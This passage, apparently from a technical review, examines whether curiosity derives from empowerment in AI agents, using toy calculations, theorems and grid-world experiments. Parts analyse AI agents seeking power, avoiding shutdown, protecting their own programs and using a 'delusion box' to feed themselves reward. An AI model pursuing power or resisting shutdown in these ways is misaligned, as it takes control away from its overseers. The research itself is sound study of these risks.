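But this answer shows only that the agent would benefit from curiosity. An agent that can't predict what a single step will do can hardly predict that a week of experiments will give it more control in a month. The premise about foresight therefore fails at the beginning, when exploration would help the agent most. Elsewhere in the essay, Cannell assumes that a new AI system starts with random actions or with behaviour from some simpler source, such as human training data. This may well get the system started, but then chance or imitation, not empowerment, explains its early exploration.

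An agent could do better if it generally expected experience to improve its predictions, even before it knew anything about this particular world. To expect this, it needs to represent itself as something that learns. Cannell reaches a similar requirement by examining the usual formula for empowerment, which treats the agent as a box outside the world that can send out any sequence of actions. He points out that some sequence of characters, if you typed it today, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. According to the formula, you can reach this money as easily as the money in your bank account, even though in practice you cannot work out what to type.

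This matters for curiosity because someone who could already send every possible sequence would gain no new options by discovering the right one. Learning becomes valuable only when the calculation includes the limits on what the agent knows and can compute. The calculation can use the agent's current beliefs, as in the two-button example, but then the agent has to predict how those beliefs will change. Either way, the agent needs a model of itself, and Cannell concedes that a realistic one "seems required for deriving curiosity/exploration automatically" from empowerment.

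Without such a model, an agent can also overlook the possibility that someone will unplug it, since the formula assumes that its actions will always take effect. The argument from curiosity to control has the same problem, because a learner that cannot foresee its own destruction will not protect itself.

Cannell does not think these difficulties are serious for advanced AI, because he expects that any system of human-level ability will have to overcome them anyway. He may be right, but the derivation then applies only to agents that have already learned a great deal.

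### Innate drives, habits and reasoning

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, raised a different problem in a comment on Cannell's essay. He said the claim that curiosity derives from empowerment could mean that people are born wanting empowerment and learn during their lives that curiosity leads to it. It could also mean that people are born curious because curiosity tended to empower their ancestors, who then left more descendants. Byrnes did not object to this evolutionary reading, but he strongly rejected the first, arguing that people and animals act out of curiosity long before they have any basis for knowing that it will bring them power.

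Cannell replied that he mostly meant the evolutionary reading. He argued that empowerment is so complex that a brain can only approximate it, and that an animal needs an efficient approximation early in life. He made an exception for things like money. People quickly come to see that money is useful, which suggested to him that they eventually learn a more direct approximation of empowerment too.

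This reply weakens the case for deriving curiosity from empowerment. If evolution produced curiosity because it was empowering, then empowerment explains why curiosity exists, but the animal still has a separate drive to learn, and removing that drive would change how it behaves. Byrnes was concerned about this distinction because of Cannell's plans for AI. If people want fun and knowledge for their own sake, an AI system that optimizes only for people's power will pursue something different from what they want.

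Byrnes distinguished three reasons why people might do something that increases their power. They may have an innate drive to do it, they may have learned from experience that it turns out well, or they may have worked out that it will, by reasoning or with the help of other people. Young animals are useful for telling these apart because they have had little time to learn. A baby mouse that has never seen a bird will run the first time one swoops, so that response must be innate. Young animals also play-fight. This presumably makes them better fighters as adults, but that benefit comes far too late for them to learn about it by trial and error.

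The hardest case Byrnes put to Cannell was the newborn bat, which flaps its wings constantly although it is too weak to fly. Flapping would be just as useless to a newborn human, who doesn't do it. Cannell answered that an agent which tries to keep its options open will discover the movements that suit its body, flapping in a bat and flailing in a baby, and that simulated bodies with rewards of this kind have even learned to walk. Such an agent needs only to estimate its options from what it knows at the time. Byrnes thought this might explain an occasional flap but not so much practice. He argued that an animal's drive for empowerment predicts an action only if the animal has come to believe that the action is empowering, even if it in fact is. His argument is sound, but the example is less secure because he assumed that bats raised alone would also practise and said that he had not checked.

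They ended up closer on curiosity than the argument suggests. Cannell mostly agreed that curiosity, in the sense of valuing information, is innate. He called it closely connected to the drive to keep options open but not the same. In his model of the brain, the planning system estimates both, and genes can influence how much weight each one gets. He thought this might partly explain why some children are very curious about the world and care less about status, while others are the reverse. A brain like this has two drives and would not need to derive curiosity from empowerment.

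### Acting curious without being curious

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, warns against confusing three things: doing what curiosity makes people do, being curious in the way that people are, and valuing curiosity for its own sake. An agent that has to understand the world to achieve its goals will probably need to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it can explain it. But it may not feel anything like human curiosity, and it may not care about learning once learning stops being useful. Soares compares this with survival. An AI system sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it can work out that it won't get the coffee if a truck hits it.

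If Soares is right, a fully successful derivation from empowerment could still produce an agent that behaves curiously without valuing knowledge for its own sake. That behaviour would make a separate curiosity drive redundant in a planner that already reasons well.

One reader replied to Soares that an individual agent may not even need curious behaviour. Curiosity is useful only if the environment holds something that the agent doesn't already know and can use, and if the agent can remember what it finds and live long enough to benefit. A fleet of robots that share their experience could do without it. Each robot would adopt one hypothesis about the world, chosen at random in proportion to its probability, and keep acting on it whatever the outcome. The fleet would learn from the results even though no individual robot sought to learn. Agents can also learn from records of what other people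 and machines have done, so they may be able to improve their world models with little exploration of their own. These possibilities weaken the premise that an agent must explore in order to know more, though some person or machine still had to explore to produce the records.

Another reader accepted that a superintelligent agent could reason its way to curious behaviour but asked how it would become so intelligent, much as Schmidhuber had when he argued for building curiosity in. Byrnes made a similar point about empowerment by imagining two learning systems in identical bodies, one given only a general reward for empowerment and the other also rewarded for a few skills known to suit the body, such as standing. He expected the second to learn faster and more reliably, especially at the start. Neither Byrnes nor the reader offered measurements.

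### When a means stops paying

An agent that learns only to gain control will stop studying a subject that has no bearing on anything it can do. It may also stop because it has too little time left to use what it would learn, or because it is wrong about what is useful. Number theory had few practical applications until cryptographers began to base encryption on it in the 1970s. A planner that had judged it useless would have stopped too early, whereas one with a built-in drive to learn mathematics would have continued. Such a drive can also waste the agent's time, since most lists of digits never become useful.

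An agent that wants control only for the sake of learning will likewise give it up when it can learn enough by doing so. A space probe that dives into a planet's atmosphere can take measurements that are impossible from orbit, but the dive destroys it. If little is left to learn from orbit, an agent rewarded for information gain would dive, while one rewarded for empowerment would stay in orbit however much the dive might reveal.

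Cases like these ought to show which kind of drive an agent has. Byrnes proposed that if people keep doing something even where it gives them no power, the drive is probably innate, though he allowed that they might instead have learned a rough rule without its exceptions. This test is hard to apply without an agreed way to measure what a situation offers. When he and Cannell discussed why people like a window that looks out on a river, Byrnes thought people could learn almost nothing from the view after three years. Cannell thought it still had real informational value, because the light and weather keep changing and a river suggests country that one could explore. They didn't settle the matter, and without such a measure, either of them could explain why people enjoy the view.

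## What the mathematics of planning supports

The verbal argument that curiosity and empowerment are each a means to the other depends on how a later gain compares with what the agent gives up now. One can calculate this exactly in a very small world.

### What control is worth to a curious agent

Suppose an agent earns reward only for information gain and has to choose, once and for all, between a lever and a key. The lever is like the earlier one, whose lamp is always red or always green, so the first pull gives 1 bit of information. The key opens a room with eight levers of the same kind, each with its own lamp. Fetching the key and opening the door takes two steps, after which the agent can pull one new lever per step.

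An agent that looks only one or two steps ahead takes the lever, because the key yields nothing in that time. At a horizon of three steps, each option yields 1 bit. At ten steps, the key yields 8 bits and the lever yields 1.

Planners often discount later rewards instead of stopping at a fixed horizon. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the lever is worth 1 bit and the key is worth γ² + γ³ + … + γ⁹ bits. At γ = 0.9, the key is worth 4.61 bits and the agent takes it. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 0.50 bits and the agent takes the lever. The two are equal at a γ of about 0.62, and the agent takes the key at any higher γ.

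If someone tells the curious agent the colors of all eight lamps, the key becomes worthless to it. An agent rewarded for empowerment would still want the key, because knowing the colors doesn't change what it can do in the room. There it can light any one of the eight lamps or none, which gives it log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of empowerment at every step, compared with 1 bit at the single lever.

Now add an observatory whose door locks behind the agent for good. Inside, the agent can only watch, while a screen shows, one step at a time, whether each of 20 stars has a companion. The agent considers both answers equally likely for every star, so each answer is worth 1 bit. (The answers are fixed facts about this world rather than random events, though an endless supply of such facts can trap a curious agent too.)

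| Horizon | Lever | Key | Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 3 steps | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 10 steps | 1 bit | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 steps | 1 bit | 8 bits | 20 bits |

At any horizon longer than one step, the agent chooses the observatory, a locked room where its empowerment is 0 from then on. A longer horizon made the agent seek control in the first example, but here it makes the observatory more attractive.

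The agent would act differently if it could visit the observatory after the room. With 30 steps, it would fetch the key, pull the eight levers and then lock itself in the observatory, for a total of 28 bits. If it went to the observatory first, it would lose the 8 bits in the room. So a curious planner keeps control as long as there is something left that it can learn only by acting, and it may give up control after that.

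### The limit on what there is to learn

How long this interest in control can last depends on how uncertain the agent was at the start. Let H₀ be the entropy of its beliefs about how the world works before it has seen anything, and Hₜ the entropy after t observations. The expected gain from the next observation is the expected fall in this entropy. When one adds up the falls over T steps, everything cancels except the first term and the last:

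E[total information gain] = H₀ − E[H_T] ≤ H₀

The inequality holds because the entropy of a list of hypotheses cannot be negative. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents that can act in any computable environment, defines information gain in this way. It also states that an agent can plan without a horizon or a discount if the initial entropy is finite, because the total information gain then converges.

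The limit applies to the expected total, so an agent can exceed it by chance. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a door is locked. The entropy of that belief is 0.08 bits, but if the door opens, the belief changes by log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The average change over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.08 bits.

The lever, the room and the observatory hold 29 bits between them. A tool can be worth no more to the curious agent than the bits it has yet to learn. On average, there are at most 2,900 steps on which the agent can expect to gain at least a hundredth of a bit. An agent rewarded for empowerment at every step faces no such limit. At the single lever, its total reward reaches 29 bits after 29 steps and keeps growing. Over a long enough life, curiosity therefore supports the pursuit of control only until the agent has learned what it can. In a world with endless new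 facts, the initial entropy can be infinite and the limit disappears. Even then, the agent may not need control to learn those facts, as the locked room with its screen showed.

### Agents built to seek knowledge

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable world, gives simpler worlds a higher prior probability, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. It cannot be run because it would need unlimited computation. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replace AIXI's external reward with information gain. They show that the resulting agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, does not treat noise as information, and avoids actions that lead to traps it cannot escape.

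The result about traps supports the argument from curiosity to control, because an agent that avoids traps keeps its options open. It fits the observatory example if a trap is bad for this agent because learning stops there. The agent can't leave a locked room with 20 bits on a screen, but it loses nothing by entering if everything outside is already familiar.

How much an agent needs control depends on its reward. An agent can also seek observations it considers improbable, which amounts to seeking information gain in a deterministic world but not in a noisy one. In a grid world from *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of these agents, two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched a tile that produced random observations, while the agent rewarded for information gain ignored it. An agent that can collect its reward from a noisy tile forever needs control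 even less than the one in the observatory.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked how far a desire for knowledge resembles a desire to survive. In their setting, the environment can rewrite the agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. A survival agent receives a reward of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some distant date. It has to protect its program because it could no longer choose informative actions if the program were broken.

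Ring and Orseau nevertheless argue that the knowledge-seeking agent cannot be reduced to a survival agent. They illustrate this with a similar agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that a damaged agent receives only predictable input, so if the agent is surprised, its program must be intact. But an intact agent may go unsurprised for a long time, so its reward differs from the survival agent's. They present this as an argument rather than a full proof, though the logic is simple, since an agent must survive to learn but may survive without learning.

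Ring and Orseau also gave their agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent write its own observations. A reward-seeking agent uses it to show itself maximal reward, and an agent that seeks correct predictions uses it to make its observations predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent does not use it constantly, because observations it has written itself reveal nothing about the world beyond the box. Ring and Orseau do not discuss empowerment, but an agent rewarded for influence over its own sensors should find the box very attractive, for the same reason that Cannell's text agent would settle for an echo command. The box thus greatly increases one kind of control but is of almost no use to a curious agent.

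### What knowledge is worth to an agent that wants control

The simplest case of the reverse argument is the pair of buttons with straight or crossed wires. The agent's empowerment is computed from a model that averages over both wirings, and a single press raises it from 0 bits to 1. If the agent has to press a button at every step and scores its empowerment after each press, its total over ten steps is 10 bits, all of which depend on what it learns from the first press.

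The general result behind this is the inequality that Salge and colleagues report, by which knowing the condition of the world cannot lower empowerment on average. The proof is short. Let K be the unknown condition, A the agent's action and S′ what it senses afterwards. For any way of choosing A without knowing K,

I(A; S′) ≤ I(A; S′, K) = I(A; S′ | K) ≤ Σ p(k) E(k)

The first step holds because learning K in addition to S′ cannot reduce the information available about A. The equality holds because K on its own carries no information about A. The last step holds because, in each condition k, no way of choosing actions can convey more information than the capacity E(k). When A is chosen to maximize the left side, that side equals the agent's empowerment when it doesn't know K. This result is called the convexity of capacity in the channel, meaning that the capacity of an average of several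 channels is at most the average of their capacities.

The same reasoning covers partial information, such as a hint that makes crossed wires more likely. It depends on several conditions, though.

The inequality applies only when the agent can get the information without spending time, risking damage or giving up an action, because it does not account for them.

The agent also has to compute its empowerment from its own beliefs. An onlooker who knows the wires are straight would calculate the agent's empowerment as 1 bit from the start, and the agent's first press would not change that figure. The average on the right also uses the agent's probabilities, so an agent with badly mistaken beliefs could expect an increase and mostly get a decrease.

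Whether testing the buttons increases empowerment also depends on which plans the agent counts. Suppose it looks two steps ahead and includes plans that react to what it sees. One plan is to press the first button, then press it again if the left lamp lights or switch to the second button if it doesn't. This makes the left lamp light at the second step whatever the wiring, and a matching plan does the same for the right lamp. The agent therefore has 1 bit of two-step empowerment before it has learned anything, and testing the buttons beforehand adds nothing. The usual formula, which considers only action sequences decided in advance and counts only the final lamp, gives 0 bits before the test and 1 bit after it.

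Nothing in this result is special to empowerment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves a matching inequality for external reward:

V*(average world) ≤ Σ w(ν) V*(ν)

Here V* is the most reward that an agent can expect, ν ranges over possible worlds and w(ν) is the agent's probability for each. An agent that wants money, paperclips or control can therefore expect that free information will not reduce its reward. This reasoning supports instrumental curiosity in nearly any planner, including one that seeks empowerment, so it gives no special reason to think that empowerment is the source of curiosity.

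A panel with eight buttons and eight lamps, wired one to one in an unknown order, helps show how much effort an empowerment-seeking agent will put into exploring. After trying k different buttons, the agent can light k lamps on purpose, or press an untried button and light one of the others. This gives it k + 1 distinguishable choices and log₂(k + 1) bits of empowerment.

| Buttons tried | Empowerment now | Information gain from the next new button |
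|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 bits |
| 1 | 1.00 bit | 2.81 bits |
| 3 | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 5 | 2.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 7 | 3.00 bits | 0 |

Suppose the alternative is a familiar panel with four buttons and four lamps, which gives 2 bits of empowerment at every step, and the agent must choose one panel permanently. Over five steps, the familiar panel gives 10 bits and the new one 9.49, so the agent chooses the familiar panel. Over six steps, the new panel gives more, 12.30 bits to 12, and over ten steps the difference grows to 24.30 to 20. Such an agent explores if its horizon is long enough, as Cannell expected. A curious agent would choose the new panel even at a horizon of one step, because it can learn nothing from the familiar one.

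The drives differ more sharply when exploration is risky. Suppose an agent has a familiar lamp that gives it 1 bit of empowerment per step. Beside it is an unlabelled switch, which with probability p opens a panel that gives 3 bits per step and otherwise cuts the power forever. Over a long future, an empowerment-seeking agent should throw the switch only if 3p > 1, or p > 1/3. If nothing else is left to learn, an agent rewarded for information gain will throw it at any p strictly between 0 and 1. At p = 0.1, the empowerment-seeking agent leaves the switch alone, while the curious agent accepts a 90% chance of losing all its control to gain an expected 0.47 bits of information.

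One response to these differences is to reward an agent for learning about its own control. *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (Becker-Ehmck et al., 2021) proposes a reward for improving the agent's estimate of its empowerment, and derives from it a single formula that combines novelty, surprise and learning progress. In simple grid worlds, the agent still had an incentive to explore everywhere, but it concentrated on places where it estimated that it had more influence and avoided random areas and traps.

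Empowerment gain rewards an agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment, so it is a form of learning progress restricted to the agent's own influence. If testing shows that the agent's two buttons are broken, the agent is rewarded for the better estimate even though its empowerment falls to 0. This is a sensible way to keep a curious agent from studying things it cannot affect, but the designer has built the curiosity in rather than derived it from a reward for empowerment. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) defines separate rewards for curiosity and empowerment and adds or multiplies them, partly because information gain improves the model that the agent needs to compute empowerment.

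### Exploration that ends in destruction

In the example of the switch, an agent can lose everything by exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this is bound to happen to a certain class of explorers, which is awkward for the view that exploration and control always go together. These agents seek external reward and are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable world their expected reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best still achievable from their current position. An agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as optimal if no agent could do better from inside the trap.

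The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true world brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The event of interest is the agent's own destruction.

The proof works by showing that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it presses an unmarked button a hundred times and then never again. In some possible world that matches the true one up to that point, a 101st press would bring maximal reward forever. This world is computable, so the agent has to do well in it, which requires pressing the button again. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses. If each press carries a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is 37% after 100 presses and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if the means of destroying itself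 eventually disappear. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent with roughly normal abilities in the real world could find some way to destroy itself.

Two agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts during which they maximise expected information gain. BayesExp starts a burst whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that shrinks toward 0 over time. The bursts become rarer because there is only a finite amount to learn, but they never stop being dangerous. The switch suggests how this can be consistent with the finding that knowledge-seeking agents avoid traps. A curious agent avoids a trap if falling into it would prevent more learning than it offers, but once the agent has learned everything else, the effect of the dangerous action may be the only thing left to find out.

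The requirement to do well in every computable world dooms these agents, rather than curiosity, as the paper's title suggests. An agent that only maximises expected reward doesn't have to meet that requirement. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 forever after, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so an optimal planner has to explore early. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, any later trial is worth less than 0.46, so it never tries again.

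An agent that explores only for the sake of empowerment should behave the same way, since it too explores only when it expects to gain more than it gives up. Ring and Orseau argue that their survival agent would also stop exploring, for instance in a world where one action deletes its program for a single step. Once the agent is sure enough of this, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the world changed and the action became harmless. Stopping is often the right decision, but it leaves the agent ignorant of things that a curious agent would have kept checking.

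Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. Mentee estimates the information gain from handing over control, and the higher the estimate, the more likely it is to do so. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Mentee gives up control in order to learn, which reverses the usual argument that a learner needs control.

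### Theorems about most goals

The best-known theorem on instrumental convergence concerns power rather than empowerment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In effect, an agent's power in a given state is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

An agent at a fork in a road can go left to one dead end, or right to a junction where it can choose among three. If the rewards at the dead ends are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the left branch has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Any four different rewards can be arranged among the dead ends in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the highest reward is on the right, so an agent that cares about its long-run average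 reward goes right. Turner and colleagues mean this kind of count when they say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. For every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Being shut down usually leaves an agent with a single dead end, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

Such a count cannot tell us what a single reward function, such as curiosity, favours. Curiosity can be in the minority, as it is in the observatory example. Most goals would favour the room with eight levers, where the agent has something to choose, but the agent rewarded for information gain locks itself in the observatory.

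Information gain also falls outside the theorem for a more technical reason. Turner and colleagues attach a fixed reward to each state of the world, but a curious agent can get 1 bit from a lever on the first pull and nothing on the second. Treating the agent's beliefs as part of the state fixes this, but the rearrangements then assign rewards to combinations of beliefs and places in every possible way, and most of them have nothing to do with learning. The results about average reward don't help either. A finite amount to learn averages 0 bits per step over an endless future, so every policy is equally good for a curious agent by that standard.

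The theorem gives even less support to the argument that control leads to curiosity. It describes agents that already follow the best policy in a finite world they can fully observe, so they have no reason to explore. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their main conclusions extend to more realistic agents. They also describe a world in which the best policy for most reward functions does not seek power. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few with very large rewards can raise it even if most gain nothing.

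Philosophers, most prominently Dmitri Gallow, have recently questioned how much such arguments can establish without assumptions about what agents want. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Gallow shows that if agents' desires meet a few constraints, there are very few goals that all of them would pursue as means, and that predicting a troubling kind of power-seeking requires more substantive assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that when desires are random, Gallow finds biases rather than guarantees, though one bias is toward choices that leave more choices later.

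Asking whether curiosity leads to control specifies the agent's final goal, which is the assumption Gallow finds missing. We can therefore calculate what a curious agent should do in a particular world, without asking how random desires behave. The answer depends on the world, as the key and the observatory show, so even full knowledge of the goal does not guarantee that curiosity leads to control in general.

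"More power" may also have no definite meaning until one knows what the power is for. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) sees some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Empowerment does rank states, by giving each a number of bits, but that ranking need not match the options' value to a curious agent, which gains nothing from the 3.17 bits in a room of levers it already knows. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible for curiosity too, since an agent that could control everything could build any instrument and visit any place, and could still give up that power at the end by locking itself in the observatory.

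### The claim that curiosity produces power-seeking directly

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the strongest mathematical claim on the subject. They argue that an ideal agent seeks power as a direct consequence of curiosity, not only as a way to secure later reward. They work with Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible plans. As the agent learns, the divergence between its prediction ζ and the best policy π* shrinks to 0.

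The link to empowerment comes from a common method of estimation. Exact empowerment is usually too hard to compute, so researchers train a second model to guess the agent's actions from their results. This gives variational empowerment, an estimate that can be too low but never too high. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the shortfall with the divergence in Self-AIXI:

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π* ‖ ζ)

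When the divergence vanishes, they conclude, the agent has maximised its variational empowerment, and so AIXI "also emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment".

The equation does not support this conclusion. Suppose the divergence falls from 1 bit to 0. In a room where the agent has 3 bits of empowerment, the estimate rises from 2 bits to 3. In a sealed box, where it has none, the estimate rises from −1 to 0. The estimate is a lower bound on empowerment, and in both places it has become exact without any change in empowerment itself. To show that the agent seeks power, one would have to show that it leaves the box for the room. But if the external reward is in the box, the best policy is to stay there, ζ learns to predict this, and the divergence vanishes while the agent's empowerment is still 0 bits.

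It is also doubtful that the second model in variational empowerment can be equated with a policy such as ζ. The model infers actions from the result they produced, while a policy selects the next action based on the past. Hayashi and Takahashi substitute one for the other without showing that they are equal. Their notation also includes the agent's actions in its history. Taken literally, the history would then always reveal the actions, and five useless moves in a sealed box would again score 2.32 bits per step.

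Empowerment maximisation is described as "curiosity-driven exploration" from the outset, so the step from curiosity to power rests on wording rather than on these equations. The illustration is an agent choosing between two regions with the same immediate reward. One allows many actions and is only partly known, while the other allows fewer actions and offers less information. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers the first region, and so would an agent that seeks information, because that region offers both more control and more to learn. Given a choice between a workshop full of familiar levers and the observatory, the empowerment-seeking agent goes to the workshop and the curious one to the observatory.

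## Small simulations that set the two drives side by side

The theorems about planning apply to agents that can work out an ideal plan. An agent that learns as it goes has a harder task, because it must compute its reward from a world model that starts out empty or wrong. Several groups have put learning agents into small artificial worlds, rewarding some for curiosity and others for empowerment, to see which explore better. In most of these comparisons, the outcome depends more on the exact reward formula than on whether the reward is called curiosity or empowerment.

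### Bonuses for an agent with a task

The three grid worlds in which Massari and colleagues tested whether empowerment can drive exploration come from MiniGrid, a software package of simple puzzles. In MultiRoom, the agent has to pass through closed but unlocked doors to reach a goal in the last of three rooms. In DoorKey, it has to find a key, carry it to a locked door and walk to a goal on the other side. In KeyCorridor, the key lies behind one door of a short corridor and opens another door, behind which there is a ball to pick up. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of cells, mostly in front of it, and earns a reward of 1 for finishing the task and nothing before that. (Massari and colleagues mention four worlds in their abstract, but they describe only these three, and their appendix lists settings for the same three.)

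All three agents learned with the same algorithm, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. The baseline agent received only the task reward, while the other two also received a small bonus at every step.

The curious agent's bonus was the loss of a network that compresses each observation into a short code and then reconstructs the observation from that code. The loss is high for observations unlike those the network has trained on. Massari and colleagues wanted the bonus to stand in for information gain. An earlier agent had used only the part of the loss that resembles information gain, but they switched to the full loss because it gave better results. Since the network does not predict what an action will do, the bonus is closer to novelty than to information gain.

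The empowerment agent had two networks that predict the next observation, s′. One knows only the present observation, s, while the other also knows the agent's action, a. The bonus is the difference between their losses:

r = loss(s → s′) − loss(s, a → s′)

It is large when knowing the action greatly improves the prediction. Each network passes its input through an internal code, and the argument that this bonus tracks empowerment relies on three assumptions about the codes and losses:

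1. One can treat the two networks' codes as a single variable.
2. The difference between the losses is close to the difference between the theoretical quantities that the losses bound.
3. Anything that raises the code's information about the action also raises the next observation's information about it. This should hold if the code has room only for what helps prediction.

The derivation has a sign error, however. Massari and colleagues equate a loss, which falls as predictions improve, with a quantity that rises. With the sign corrected, the same assumptions turn the bonus into a penalty on the code's information about the action. The first assumption causes the problem, because if the two codes are the same, the network that is given the action has no predictive advantage to reward.

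A simpler argument supports the bonus better. Leaving aside the cost of the codes, if both networks predicted as well as possible, the average bonus would be I(A; S′ | s), the information that the agent's actual choice of action gives about what it senses next. This is realized empowerment over one step, which cannot exceed potential empowerment.

The same idealisation suggests why such an agent explores. In a world where every action has a fixed result, the bonus for a single step is −log₂ of the probability that the agent's usual behaviour would have led to s′. If each action also leads to a different state, an action the agent takes 90% of the time earns 0.15 bits, and one it takes 1% of the time earns 6.64 bits. The bonus therefore favours rare actions with distinct effects, much as a novelty reward would. An agent could explore for this bonus without expecting to gain more control later.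 Random layouts and the agent's narrow view complicate the real bonus, but it should still tend to favour such actions.

Massari and colleagues trained each agent ten times in each world. They recorded how many frames, or time steps, passed before its average reward over eight episodes first reached 1. They counted a run that never succeeded as 10 million frames. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

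| World | Baseline | Curious | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6.7 million (4.3 million) | 330,000 (80,000) | 670,000 (240,000) |
| DoorKey | 2.8 million (2.6 million) | 1.2 million (0.5 million) | 2.7 million (2.9 million) |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 (70,000) | 280,000 (60,000) | 210,000 (40,000) |

In MultiRoom, both bonuses helped a great deal, and the curious agent needed about half as many frames as the empowerment agent.

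In DoorKey, the differences were not statistically significant. The baseline and the empowerment agent each failed only in the third run, which was also unusually slow for the curious agent. Without that run, the curious agent was significantly faster than the other two, whose averages fell to about 2.0 million frames for the baseline and 1.9 million for empowerment. But this result is weak because it depends on dropping a run after seeing the data.

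The empowerment agent was fastest in KeyCorridor. Its lead over the curious agent is clear, but its lead over the baseline has a p-value of 0.041, against the usual threshold of 0.05. Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose the direction of the tests after looking at the learning curves. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. They also tuned the networks and the weight of the bonus by hand for each agent and world, so some of the differences may arise because some agents were tuned better than others.

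These results support the claim that a bonus for having an effect can help an agent find a rare external reward, and that in some worlds it helps as much as a bonus for novelty. They don't show that an agent rewarded only for empowerment would learn about its world, because every agent was also pursuing the task, and the experiment measured how soon the agent succeeded rather than how accurate its model became.

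### Which reward explores best

Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), removed the task and measured exploration directly. They wrote a program that generates worlds of 100 states, arranged as rooms joined by branching corridors. A room can be ordinary or one of three special types: a sink, which many one-way connections lead into; a source, which many lead out of; or stochastic, where moves go to a random neighbouring state. The main tests used five classes of world: one with four ordinary rooms, three with one special room each, and one with a room of every type.

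Each agent started with no knowledge of the world and sought one of six rewards. Five were novelty, information gain, surprise, one-step empowerment and maximum occupancy, which rewards varied actions and results. The sixth was for reaching states that are hard to reach from anywhere but the current state, such as those beyond a bottleneck.

Gruaz and colleagues judged each agent by how many states it discovered, how accurate its estimated transition probabilities became, and how evenly it spread its visits. They ran every agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each class, then repeated the comparison in 135 further classes with 100 worlds each. Across those classes, agents seeking information gain discovered the most states and built the most accurate models, while agents seeking novelty spread their visits most evenly.

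The structure of the world could change this order. In worlds with a sink, novelty-seeking agents discovered states fastest, because agents seeking information gain or surprise try every action and many actions lead back to the sink. In worlds with a source, novelty was a poor way to build a model, because an agent has to return to the source room many times to learn where all its exits go, and a novelty-seeking agent avoids going back. Gruaz and colleagues also arranged 96 states either in a line or as a branching tree, each with a small sink. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovering states in the line and among the worst in the tree, where the agent tended to keep moving to new places and leave side branches untried.

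An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures in every class. The results were similar when Gruaz and colleagues hid an external reward in the world. Agents driven by information gain found the reward fastest if it was there from the start, or if they learned its location after 2,000 steps. Agents driven by novelty did best if the reward appeared unannounced after 2,000 steps, because they had kept visiting every part of the world.

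Empowerment did badly on every measure in every class. The cause lies in how the agent estimates the chance that action a in state s leads to s′:

P̂(s′|s,a) = [C(s,a,s′) + 1/100] / [C(s,a) + 1]

C(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and C(s,a,s′) is the number of times doing so led to s′. For an untried action, the formula gives every state a probability of 1/100. In an unexplored place, all actions therefore have the same predicted results, so the agent calculates that its empowerment is 0.

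Take a junction with two exits that always lead to two different places, so that its true empowerment is 1 bit. The formula gives the following values as the agent gets to know it:

| Times the agent has tried each exit | Estimated empowerment | Information gain from one more try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.93 bits |
| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 0.90 bits | 0.0005 bits |

As an agent gets to know a place, its estimate of its empowerment there rises and the information it gains there falls. An agent that seeks the highest estimated empowerment will therefore return to a junction it knows, even if an unexplored one nearby has ten exits. When Gruaz and colleagues calculated all six rewards along the path of an agent moving at random through unfamiliar worlds, empowerment was negatively correlated with each of the other five.

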